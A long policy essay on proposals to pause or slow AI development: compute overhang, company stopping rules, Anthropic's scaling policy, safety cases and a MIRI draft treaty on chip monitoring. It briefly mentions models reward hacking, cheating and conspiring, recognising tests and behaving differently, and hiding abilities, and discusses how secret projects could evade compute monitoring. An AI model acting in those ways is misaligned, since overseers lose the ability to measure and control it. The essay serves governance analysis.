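|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| Pause, then no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| Pause, then a limit that doubles each year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Pause that also bans buying chips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

If the pause ends all at once, developers go straight from 1 unit to 6.4. A ban on buying chips delays and shrinks the jump but doesn't prevent it, because chip designers keep improving their products. Raising the limit gradually works better, but as Belrose pointed out, the computing power available for training still grows faster than it would have without a pause. In the example, it doubles in each of the last two years instead of growing by less than half each year. She also doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule while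 other countries were catching up.

Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate during a pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued at half speed during a three-year pause, algorithms would become nearly five times as efficient. Together with the extra chips, this would make the first training run afterwards equivalent to one about 30 times as large as the last run before the pause. Without a pause, training runs would have become equivalent to ones about 144 times as large over the same three years, but in yearly steps averaging about fivefold. The pause would therefore slow progress overall but make the first step after it much larger.

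One of Belrose's own reasons for optimism is also a reason to worry less about that step. She argued that sudden leaps are unlikely in normal conditions because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. If so, six times as many chips would bring less than six times the improvement.

Still, the objection has become stronger. AI companies now have many paying customers, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips during a pause, and they could switch some of those chips to training when it ended. AI also does a growing share of AI research, and existing models could keep looking for better algorithms during a pause. This doesn't rule out a pause, but any plan for one has to include how it would end.

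### Who would stop, and who would carry on

Rohin Shah raised the problem of overhang in a comment on Grace's 2022 essay, and added that a slowdown would probably penalise the developers who cared most about safety. For example, if a public campaign led to limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, those limits would restrict companies with safety teams but might not cover companies that dismiss the idea and say they are only making powerful tools.

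A law could avoid this mistake by applying to every large training run, whatever the company calls its product. The problem is harder to avoid when a company stops voluntarily. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that careful companies should stop even if their rivals continue and that worried employees should resign. His backup plan, if nobody can arrange a global pause, is for careful companies to use their lead to work on safety, but a company that had already stopped would no longer have a lead.

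Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop its frontier training runs, move staff to alignment and products, and resume the runs if nobody followed. The company would risk part of its lead for a chance of starting a wider pause. This is a good answer to the claim that stopping first means giving up, though a company with a lead of only two months could not stay paused for long.

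Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says Alexander's backup plan is much the same as openly trying to dominate everyone else, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore build powerful AI first. Any developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will stop development.

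Careful developers have also become harder to identify since the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies with the best intentions are only slightly safer than their rivals, their falling behind does less harm. Several of these companies now want rules that would bind all developers, which would remove most of their competitive disadvantage within the United States.

A national pause could still drive research to other countries. Belrose predicted that the researchers least worried about safety would join labs in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely, and that illegal labs would rent chips abroad. Belrose also expected other governments to encourage this in the hope of getting ahead. One reply was that a national pause could serve as a stop-gap until countries agreed on stronger regulation. Belrose answered in the comments that calling a pause a stop-gap does not make a global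 agreement more likely.

Manheim thought she expected too much of treaties. He pointed to the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to limits on nuclear weapons, and argued that most agreements do some good even when they don't fully achieve their aims. Carlsmith points out that governments already forbid some kinds of research on chemical and biological weapons at home. He worries more about secret programmes in other countries. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty banning them.

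Algorithmic progress makes secret work more dangerous over time. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years, and a country with a seventh, roughly China's position, would take just under two. Progress would probably be slower in practice, because researchers need chips for experiments and would have no new American models to copy, though automated research could speed it up again.

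On these numbers, the United States could safely pause alone for several months but not several years. Leicht (2026) suggests in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that American politicians may already have stopped treating China as a sufficient reason to do nothing.

### Fewer models to learn from

In 2023 Belrose objected that a pause would confine alignment research to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general AI to study, and she thought their theories were at best of little use and at worst misleading. She cited MIRI's failed research as one example.

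That history is good evidence that researchers need real models, but much weaker evidence that they had learned all they could from GPT-4. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked told him they still had plenty of work to do with it.

Belrose's objection was partly right about 2023, because a pause then would have delayed the discovery of how agents cheat and conspire. It is much weaker in 2026, since researchers now have far more to study than GPT-4 and are a long way from understanding the models they have.

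Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argued, gradient descent would almost surely make it less likely to do so, because the plan would not help the model earn human approval. This argument works only for bad behaviour that doesn't improve a model's score. Reward hacking does, so training can encourage it. People who relied on this argument to oppose a pause should be less confident now than in 2023.

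Someone who accepts that capable models are useful might still want to pause later. In 2023 Alexander called this a "surgical pause". If less careful rivals were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. But nobody might recognise the right moment to start it.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a long pause without waiting for that moment. He argued in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) that once smarter-than-human AI existed, people would have very little time to learn how to make it safe. In 2023 the two approaches could easily have led to pauses many years apart. But Jurkovic now puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Anyone who accepts that forecast and still wants a surgical pause should want it quite soon.

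### Who would control the pause

Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. A single country could avoid this with a regulator that approves AI models without building any, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. But rival countries have no neutral regulator that they would all trust with their secrets, so they might merge their work into one enormous project, or one country might become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Belrose considers this danger so serious that she would oppose a global pause even if governments could arrange one.

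Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive. As chips and algorithms improve, people need less equipment to train a given model, and eventually a laptop might be enough. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or let the pause fail. Carlsmith thinks controlling large numbers of chips could work for at least a few years. But he says the surveillance needed to find every secret research project would be "extremely scary".

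Alexander called it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or keep them, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. He may well be right, but then a pause lasting several decades would probably collapse, so his argument against the risk of tyranny doesn't make such a pause more practical.

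Unrestricted development could also concentrate power, in whichever company or government finished first. A pause might give other countries time to prevent that. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting dates on which their powers expire. These safeguards seem adequate for a pause of a year or two. MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades, and no government has tried anything similar, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would keep working for that long.

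### Backlash and bad design

A clumsy restriction could also make people hostile to AI safety without making anyone safer. Mowshowitz came to believe that the 2023 letter may have done some of this damage. Belrose expected the decision about when to lift a pause to become a culture war almost unrelated to the state of safety research.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, said he would welcome a moratorium even if enforcement began weakly at home and had not yet begun abroad, because it would show other countries how seriously the government took the threat. He stressed that he had very low confidence in this. He contrasted it with a pause by executive order that officials enforced inconsistently and the next president would probably cancel. Such a pause could anger people and leave an overhang, but gain little time.

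Many people now fear a badly designed pause. Leicht expects fast AI progress to frighten politicians into acting soon, whether or not anyone has given them a good plan. Without a good plan, they might shut down a company or two, ban new models, or tell company heads that AI self-improvement is forbidden. If Leicht is right, people who fear a bad pause have a strong reason to help design a better one.

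Grace thinks her colleagues are too nervous about the public. She complains that some treat it as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake.

### Would development ever restart?

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause might not stay temporary. The moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a lasting ban, and strict regulation more or less stopped the building of nuclear power plants for decades. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 grew into a complete phase-out. Manheim was not convinced that governments would keep a ban on AI indefinitely once everyone agreed it was unnecessary.

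Alexander would consider a permanent stop a disaster. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century was more than 50 percent. He still supported a short, carefully planned pause, since it could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of going without AI.

wolajacy gave an economic version of the argument in November 2026. In this account, AI advances because chips improve and because investors keep putting in more money. The money produces visible progress, which attracts more money. If a pause broke that cycle, investors would take fright and the field would enter an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Only the improvement in chips would remain.

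Cheaper computing power might be enough to restart progress. Suppose spending on AI chips fell by 90 percent and never recovered, but the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years. Developers could afford their old amount of computing power again after a little over eight years, and better algorithms would shorten the wait. Chips might improve more slowly without demand from AI companies, which could lengthen the delay but would not make it permanent.

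AI companies are also better able to survive a pause than they were in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have large revenues and could keep selling existing models. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would probably still lose a lot of money, and some companies might fail. But it seems unlikely that investors would permanently abandon a technology that had already earned so much.

Grace compares the fear that AI development would never restart to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that the choice is between now and never. He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they want people to take the time to do it properly.

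The fears of an AI winter and an overhang also conflict. Chips pile up only if companies keep buying them, and companies would buy far fewer if investment collapsed. A short pause that everyone expected to end would make an overhang more likely, while a long or indefinite one would make a winter more likely. Critics can reasonably raise each objection against a different proposal, but they can't use both at full strength against the same pause.

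## Can companies' own stopping rules do the job?

Some objections to a pause are weaker if the pause begins only when a model becomes dangerous. Researchers could keep studying safe models until then, and a company would know in advance what it had to do to start again. Since 2023, AI companies have offered conditional pauses of this kind in what they call responsible scaling policies, which are published rules linking levels of capability to the safeguards a company needs before it goes further.

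### How a stopping rule works

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. Its rule on chemical and biological weapons, which it has since reworded, shows the steps:

1. Anthropic sets a capability threshold. In the current wording, a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
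2. Staff test new models to see how close they are. Under the first policy, they had to test again after three months of improvements, or once effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. They also had to leave a sixfold margin below the threshold, so that a model was unlikely to pass it between tests.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must have certain safeguards. These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the weights.
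4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops. Anthropic's original promise, as PC Gamer quotes it, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outran its safety procedures.

The fourth step is what makes the policy a conditional pause. Without it, a company that missed its own standard could simply carry on.

### The dispute in 2023

Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, argued in 2023 that people who wanted a pause should campaign for policies like it instead. Anyone who wants a temporary pause must have some idea of what should end it, so they might as well write that condition into a policy. Companies also give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so it is easier to get them to accept strict conditions on models they have not built yet. Hubinger hoped governments would then turn the voluntary policies into law, since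 it is fairly easy to regulate an industry when most of it already follows the rule.

Hubinger admitted that the plan had a gap. He thought testers could reliably measure what a model could do, but not whether it would do it. He wanted companies to explicitly leave the safety test for the most dangerous models blank, and to stop at that point if researchers had not filled it in. One critic feared that people would fill the blank with whatever they could already measure, and compared them to neuroscientists who cannot say what attention is but keep recording how fast people react to green blocks on a screen.

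Connor Leahy and a co-author, Gabe, objected to the campaign for these policies more than to their contents. They said many people in the safety community privately believed that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly backed scaling policies because a halt seemed unrealistic. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even when every statement was literally true. It also made their work harder, because when they asked for a halt, people told them that most safety experts thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

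A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. That seems right, as long as they admit they want $20 when asked. Another commenter wondered whether most people at the companies and funders wanted a halt. Leahy and Gabe offered no evidence beyond their own conversations.

The sceptics had a stronger argument about money. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had a large incentive to decide that its models had not reached a threshold, because Amazon had just promised it $4 billion.

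### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic kept the promise to stop for more than two years, but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science of testing was too immature to set a precise one. It also allowed six months of improvements between tests instead of three. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt more tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders. It also broadened the policy by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

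Anthropic gave up the promise itself in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, gives the reason. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

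The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks every developer should do from what it promises to do itself. For example, the policy recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, developers show that even thieves backed by a major state could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and regular reports on risk. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these "are not hard commitments".

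Some promises to delay remain. They apply when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that passes the threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
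| A rival is close and cannot make that argument, or Anthropic does not know | No promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first promise amounts to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. But the last row covers the situation people fear most, a close race against careless rivals. It also covers the common case in which a company lacks clear evidence about its competitors' secret models.

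In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the company for abandoning its commitments openly instead of quietly breaking them later. Still, the episode counts against part of Hubinger's argument. A promise about distant models is easy to make because it requires little at the time, and for the same reason it may not last until those models arrive.

Anthropic's rivals have been no more eager to act alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules". This leaves open what OpenAI would do if governments set no rules. Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind, like Amodei, has suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators got involved.

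If the problem is stopping alone, companies could agree to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the research centre GovAI, describes four ways to do this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or make a collective agreement to pause. They could also hire one auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model failed, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Sharing an auditor would address Anthropic's objection fairly well, because a company would not lose ground to the others in the scheme, but it would not stop developers who refused to join.

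### Has a model crossed the line?

A stopping rule also depends on someone noticing that a model has reached the threshold. In 2023 Hubinger thought testers could already do this well, but Anthropic's experience with its threshold for automated research suggests that detection has become much harder.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

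Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate for Anthropic compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR puts recent progress at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which in Anthropic's example means a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. The threshold lies well inside that range, so even a very detailed outside study could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

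Several people nevertheless had to reach a judgement during 2026:

- In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this.
- In August, Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Its best tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to reveal much more, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's 186-page document.
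- On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.
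- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a rule that stopped development when a model crossed the threshold would have had no effect that week, while a rule based on the trend would have stopped development entirely. Anthropic's actual policy followed neither rule, because crossing the threshold requires a delay only if the company has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably safe.

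Better tests would help, though they may be hard to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of its assessment, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

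Companies can miss problems even when no model is deceiving them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company also told investors it had once noticed only afterwards that AI had dramatically sped up its progress.

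Outsiders cannot easily check the company's judgement either. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for this subject, but readers still have to trust the evaluators, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

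Anthropic can also change the threshold. It revised the definition of automated research in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI was making a dramatic difference but overall progress was steady or slowing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that companies will generally find a way round a threshold if crossing it looks harmless, and will act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed one. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the July change, so the change was not simply a way to avoid it. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the public depends on the judgement of a few executives for protection, and the written rule adds little.

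### Has any company actually stopped?

Companies delayed models in 2026, but apparently not because a scaling policy forced them to. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

Later that month, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That pause came after the attack, but a stopping rule is supposed to trigger a pause before harm occurs.

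Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also decided to delay a pre-training run by six weeks and try a short waiting period. The announcement is too recent for anyone to know how long the pause will last. Amodei presented these voluntary measures as first steps towards laws he would like to see, not as requirements of the scaling policy.

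The company's other research continued during the six-week delay to pre-training. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Stopping one stage of development does little if staff can keep improving their methods and then use them in the next run.

A stopping rule could be useful even if it never stops anyone. Anthropic believes its earlier policy acted as a "forcing function" because the threat of having to stop pushed different teams to finish safeguards on time. This is plausible, and a list of delays would not show this benefit. But the threat depended on Anthropic's promise to stop, which it has now mostly withdrawn.

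### Should a company have to prove that a model is safe?

Many people who want to slow AI development would require safety cases from companies instead of relying on their promises. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to train or deploy. If outside auditors found it unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it dealt with their concerns.

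The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong way to slow down at present. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Westover argues that even with this box, it would be a mistake to block only harmful deployments. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, while the company was waiting to deploy it. The company could also fail to stop in time, like a driver who plans to brake just before a cliff and finds the brakes weaker than expected.

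Westover adds that a promise to stop later is less persuasive to other countries than a costly slowdown now, and that stopping at an unpredictable date could leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In 2023, Hubinger wanted companies to leave much the same question open. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models anyway because so much money is at stake, so that companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The AI Futures Project would rather start with limits that require no judgement about a particular model, such as a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research.

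Amodei disagrees and would rather block models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposed law would address part of Westover's argument because companies would have to assess risks, including security risks, before training a model or using it internally. Regulators could then step in before there was a finished model to steal. They would have more trouble protecting a new algorithm, which a company can discover without a large training run.

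The best reply on Amodei's side is that requiring proof of safety can become a halt. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, an honest auditor should refuse to approve it until the science improves. Westover accepts that safety cases might lead to too long a pause. Safety cases also give companies a reason to invest in safety, because better evidence lets them move sooner, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies alike. Leicht similarly describes pacing as going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when they are not.

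So the outcome depends heavily on whether auditors can block a company's decisions. Under Anthropic's current policy, they cannot. Outside reviewers publish comments, but the chief executive and one other official make the final decision. METR raised criticisms in February but had no power to delay anything. Lifland supports giving a government regulator that power, although he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions. But a regulator would still have to interpret the kind of evidence that left METR and Anthropic uncertain in November.

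That is a good reason to use both methods. A cap on research could start before anyone knew how to judge a safety case, and the power to block a model would still be useful if a dangerous one appeared despite the cap. Anthropic has moved some way towards this view, accepting in an October roadmap that policies against dangerous deployments may need to be supplemented by a measure on the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to produce a framework by January 15, 2027.

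## How would an international agreement to halt development work?

A treaty between the leading AI powers could bind rival companies and other countries, which a single company's stopping rule or a single country's law can't do. The fullest draft of one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would start a coalition that other countries would join later.

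The first of the draft's fifteen articles forbids members to develop superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, and nobody knows how close developers can get to superintelligence without creating it by accident. Most of the other articles therefore restrict the computing power, chips and research used to develop AI.

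### Limits on training

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

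These limits are low. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the upper limit allows, and even the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much. The team set the limits low to leave a margin for better algorithms. It would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Companies could keep running and selling their existing models.

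### Finding and watching the chips

The draft requires owners to house any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster could not easily break the main limit.

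Large data centres are easy to find. A site with more than 10,000 chips shows up in satellite images, and one with hundreds of thousands uses as much power as a small city. The team is unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and thinks sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would then depend more on sales records, interviews and informants.

The draft is inconsistent about how long this would take. One article gives countries 120 days to register and move all their clusters. An appendix sets a slower timetable that puts the largest sites under monitoring on the first day, those with more than 1,000 chips by day 10, those with more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The slower timetable seems more realistic, because the team expects the smallest clusters to be hard to find.

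New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run a finished one. Connecting chips with slow cables can therefore prevent large-scale training while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.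 The team thinks it would take two to five years to develop monitoring devices that sit inside the chips and can resist tampering by a government.

### Why a compute limit weakens

Models can become more capable under a fixed limit on training compute as algorithms improve. If better algorithms make training *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years, training at the limit can achieve what would have taken *g*^*t* times as much compute at the start. After three years, that is 27 times as much if *g* = 3 and 1,000 times as much if *g* = 10.

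Estimates of *g* vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared individual models directly and got estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they called the method quite unreliable.

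Aaron Scher, who helped write the treaty, used much the same method and got the highest headline figure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher 2025) measures how much less computing power other developers need over time to match a level of capability after some model first reaches it. With Scher's own weights for different levels of capability, the computing power needed fell about 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The median was 16-fold. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

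The table uses these rates to estimate how long after Grok 4's release someone could train an equally capable model within each of the treaty's main limits, if research continued at the same speed.

| Yearly gain | Source | What a fixed limit buys after three years | Grok 4's equal fits under 10²⁴ FLOP after | Grok 4's equal fits under 10²² FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others in 2024 | 27 times as much | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
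| 10 | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 20 | Scher's overall judgement | 8,000 times | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 216,000 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

The last column matters most, because 16 unmonitored H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in a week.

The higher rates are questionable. A commenter told Scher that the method could not be trusted because its results for different levels of capability ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more computation on each answer. But Scher and the commenter had fairly similar forecasts for the following year. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall, and the commenter's forecast implied about 13-fold.

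Catch-up progress also measures how few resources developers need to repeat what others have already done, often through distillation. Under a halt, a secret project trying to surpass today's best models would have no stronger models to copy. A rate of 60 is therefore a poor guide to how soon such a project could build superintelligence, though it may be a fair guide to how soon a small secret project could match today's best models.

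A cap on the size of training runs might even slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years might bring only a 20-fold gain in tiny training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. It finds that most of the larger gain came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost* suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may come from using more computing power. If so, a cap would make new ideas less valuable. But the treaty's cap is 100 million times the size of those tiny runs, so it would leave room for a lot of improvement.

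### Why the draft also bans research

Regulators could lower the limits every year as algorithms improve, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 0.6 of an H100 could do after three years what 16 H100s could do at the start. MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers. Inspectors would therefore have to start monitoring home computers within about five years, or about two if the yearly gain were tenfold. The MIRI team doubts that governments could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

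Progress can also come in sudden leaps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the required computing power to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. The team worries that another such leap could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The treaty would therefore ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The ban would also cover research on more efficient AI chips, better ways of manufacturing them, and distributed training, which spreads one training run across many small clusters. Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize), who also helped write the treaty, reports that AI companies still publish research on distributed training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that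 governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled opponent might evade such checks.

This is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a government can count chips but can't see what a few people are thinking about. The team proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, which is few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the team admits that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

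The ban on research would also restrict freedom more than any other part of the agreement. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, and punish violators severely enough to deter others. The closest American precedent is the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated free speech. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, because much of the relevant knowledge is already public.

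The team calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defends this one by arguing that the alternative is worse for freedom. Whoever first built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This is a good argument for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting surveillance and censorship now to prevent something they think unlikely.

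The treaty could also use gentler methods. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. After the Cold War, an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. The treaty could similarly provide funding for AI researchers to change fields, which would probably provoke less opposition than prison sentences.

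The draft agreement lets existing models keep running because the team judged, in August 2025, that they could not do much to advance superintelligence. In November 2026, however, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Barnett points out that rules aimed at human researchers work far less well if models can do the research. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using models for, as well as whether they were training new ones. The team had hoped to avoid this problem and doesn't know how difficult those checks would be.

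Ordering companies to delete such a model would not be enough, either. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips, but according to Barnett, anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company destroyed every copy, it would have no way to prove this to a rival country.

### Could a country cheat?

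Under the draft, any member could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers, and members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would continue to investigate independently.

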